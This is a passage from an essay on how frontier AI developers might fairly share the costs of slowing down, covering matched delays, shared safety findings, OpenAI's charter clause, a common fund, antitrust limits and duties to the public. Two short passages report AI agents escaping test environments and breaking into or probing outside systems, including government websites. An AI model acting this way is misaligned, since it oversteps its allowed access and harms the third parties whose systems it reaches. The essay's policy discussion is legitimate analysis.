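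### Ways to share the cost

For Alder and Birch, matching delays would be better than payment. If Alder waits alone, the two companies gain $60 million between them, so Birch would have to pay Alder $250 million to leave each with $30 million. If Birch waits too, each gains $60 million and nobody has to work out which customers left because of the delay.

Equal delays aren't always equal sacrifices, though. The company with the best model may lose many customers in six weeks, while one a year behind may lose hardly any. A start-up with two months' cash might not survive the wait. Under Becker's test of equal marginal sacrifice, the company a year behind would owe more than six weeks, or would also owe something else, such as staff to help with testing. The start-up would owe less time, as long as its own model was safe.

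Exchanging safety findings is a much smaller burden. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that models had reached outside systems during tests. A developer that explains exactly how its test environment failed can save the others from the same mistake, and the fitting return is an equally frank report when one of their own tests goes wrong. The meetings promised in the accord would be a good place for these reports. A company that attended every meeting to learn from the others but reported nothing would owe them something even by Simmons's strict test, because it would have gone out of its way to accept the benefit.

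OpenAI made a far more demanding promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

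The clause would let the leader take its time, because at least one rival would have stopped competing with it. But the company that stopped would give up its chance of winning, which is a much greater sacrifice than a six-week delay. The leader would then owe that company something in return, perhaps a share of the profits and a say in how to use the system.

The follower also has to believe that the leader is safe. In November 2026 Altman said he didn't know whether Anthropic's AI development was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, explains why a developer with such doubts might refuse to stop. If it sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds the technology quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does, it will expect stopping alone to make the outlook worse. Two rivals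 can easily both believe this about themselves, and at least one must be wrong. The clause would therefore work better if an outside body decided which project deserved help.

Developers could also pay into a common fund. Five companies with a combined annual revenue of $150 billion would raise $150 million a year if each contributed 0.1%. The money could pay for evaluators whom no single company had chosen, and for adapting one developer's safety method so that the others could use it. Nvidia should probably contribute too, since it mainly sells chips and profits from the race without having to delay a leading model of its own. The fund shouldn't pay developers to hold models back, because a company could then make money by building something too dangerous to release.

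### What competition law allows

An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action accusing the companies behind those products of violating antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever the suit's legal merits, the subscribers have a reasonable complaint, because they may pay the same price each month and wait longer for improvements.

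Such an agreement can be illegal even if its intentions are good. In 1978 a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court held that nobody can defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is itself unreasonable. In 2013 it held that a drug company can break the law by paying a rival to keep a cheaper version of a drug off the market. A large payment from Birch to Alder for staying off the market might invite comparison with the drug company's payment.

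Amodei accepted in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver, but that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

Developers can still do a good deal without a waiver. A company can decide on its own to wait after a rival does, although the lawsuit shows that public promises to slow down carry some legal risk. Publishing a safety method is legally safer than discussing release dates. Companies can also lobby for a law that applies to all of them. Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a government agency extends the period, before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. Even if a rival can't lawfully promise Anthropic a matching delay,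 it can support a rule that would require one.

### Whether holding back is a favour

A critic could argue that rivals owe a cautious developer nothing, because AI developers build the systems they hold back, whereas a nurse on an infectious ward didn't create the disease. If a man has been firing a rifle towards a village and stops, the villagers don't owe him anything for the enjoyment he gave up, and neither do the men beside him who are still firing. Nobody is owed compensation for doing less of what they had no right to do. If they were, the most reckless company would have the most to gain, because it could create a great danger and then charge others for reducing it.

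Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is also unimpressed by Anthropic's caution. He had earlier compared the company to a motorist in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. Anthropic's own warning to investors supports the criticism. Basu reports that the company's share prospectus said the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race. If he is right, the company helped create the pressure that puts it at a disadvantage when it is cautious.

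Every developer has to make its own models acceptably safe at its own expense. Before OpenAI paused its training in September, its agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including American and Australian government websites. The pause may have been costly, but rivals don't owe OpenAI anything for fixing its own fault.

A developer can do more than it owes the public. Suppose one developer, Alder, spends $60 million on a method that stops its model from explaining how to make explosives, a repair it owed the public. It then spends $2 million publishing the method in a form that others can use. Another developer, Birch, has a model with the same fault and the same duty to repair it, and saves $60 million by adopting Alder's method. Alder had no duty to do Birch's research, and Birch chose to use the result, so Birch should pay at least half of the $2 million. Paying half of the full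 $62 million, or providing a method of similar value next time, would be fairer, because both companies needed the work and only Alder did it.

A developer can also take on more than its own share of caution by delaying a release. Even if Alder's model already met the standard that every developer ought to meet, Alder might wait a month so that hospitals and banks could strengthen their computer systems before any model of that kind came out. Rivals about to release similar models would also benefit from the better defences.

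It is harder to say whether Anthropic's six-week delay was a contribution of this kind. Amodei explains that the company decided to raise the standard of alignment and security it required. If the existing standard was too low, Anthropic spent the delay fixing a problem it had to fix anyway. If that standard was good enough, some of the delay was a contribution to everyone's safety. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and Häggström thinks that development must stop. If either is right, none of the leading developers has done its own share yet, so none is owed anything for exceeding it. Developers that want credit for their caution should therefore first agree on a standard and let somebody else judge whether they have met it.

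The critic also overlooks what a less careful rival owes. Suppose two haulage firms have a duty to let their drivers sleep. One does, and it loses contracts to the other, which keeps its drivers on the road all night. The first firm can't ask for payment for obeying a safety rule, but it can demand that its competitor obey the rule too. Similarly, if Alder and Birch have the same fault and only Alder waits to repair it, Birch owes it to Alder, as well as to the public, to stop and make the repair. Birch also has no good claim to keep the $200 million of business it gained while Alder waited.

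### Companies and people outside the agreement

If the leading developers all wait six weeks, they are still in the lead when they start again. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led people to accuse it of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A rule can have this effect whatever its supporters intend. Suppose the accord's four layers of control cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up with $40 million.

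This is a good reason to base the rules on how dangerous a model is. A start-up whose models can do little harm should need few controls, while one that trains a model as capable as Anthropic's should need the same controls as Anthropic. The common fund could help small companies pay for them. The large developers should also publish what they learn at their meetings, apart from details that would help attackers. Otherwise, newcomers will have to pay for research that the members get free.

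Developers outside the agreement owe its members less than the members owe one another. A Chinese company outside the accord hasn't promised anything, and Simmons would say it owes nothing for a slowdown it merely benefits from. If it adopts a safety method that Anthropic published, it has accepted that benefit, and it must make its own models safe in any case. But developers that have slowed down will find it hard to wait while an outsider catches up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and a six-week delay uses up almost a quarter of a six-month lead. American companies therefore have a selfish reason as well as a moral one to offer outsiders safety findings and a say in the rules. Lifland thinks reducing the risk far enough probably requires international coordination.

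The public faces the danger but has no vote on a company's board and usually no share of its profits, so developers must not repay one another at the public's expense. If Alder publishes a useful safety method and Birch returns the favour by keeping quiet about a later accident at Alder, the two companies may be even, but the public is worse off. A common fund also shouldn't pay the damages when a member's carelessness hurts people, because careful companies would then be paying for careless ones. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that companies should stay liable, in proportion to their fault, for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

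Delay can harm the public too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to cure many more. If a slowdown postpones a treatment by a month, some patients who would have lived will die, and no payment between developers can make up for that. Developers can at least try to delay only the dangerous work. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, covers research on making AI more capable, so it wouldn't stop a medical laboratory from using a new model immediately.
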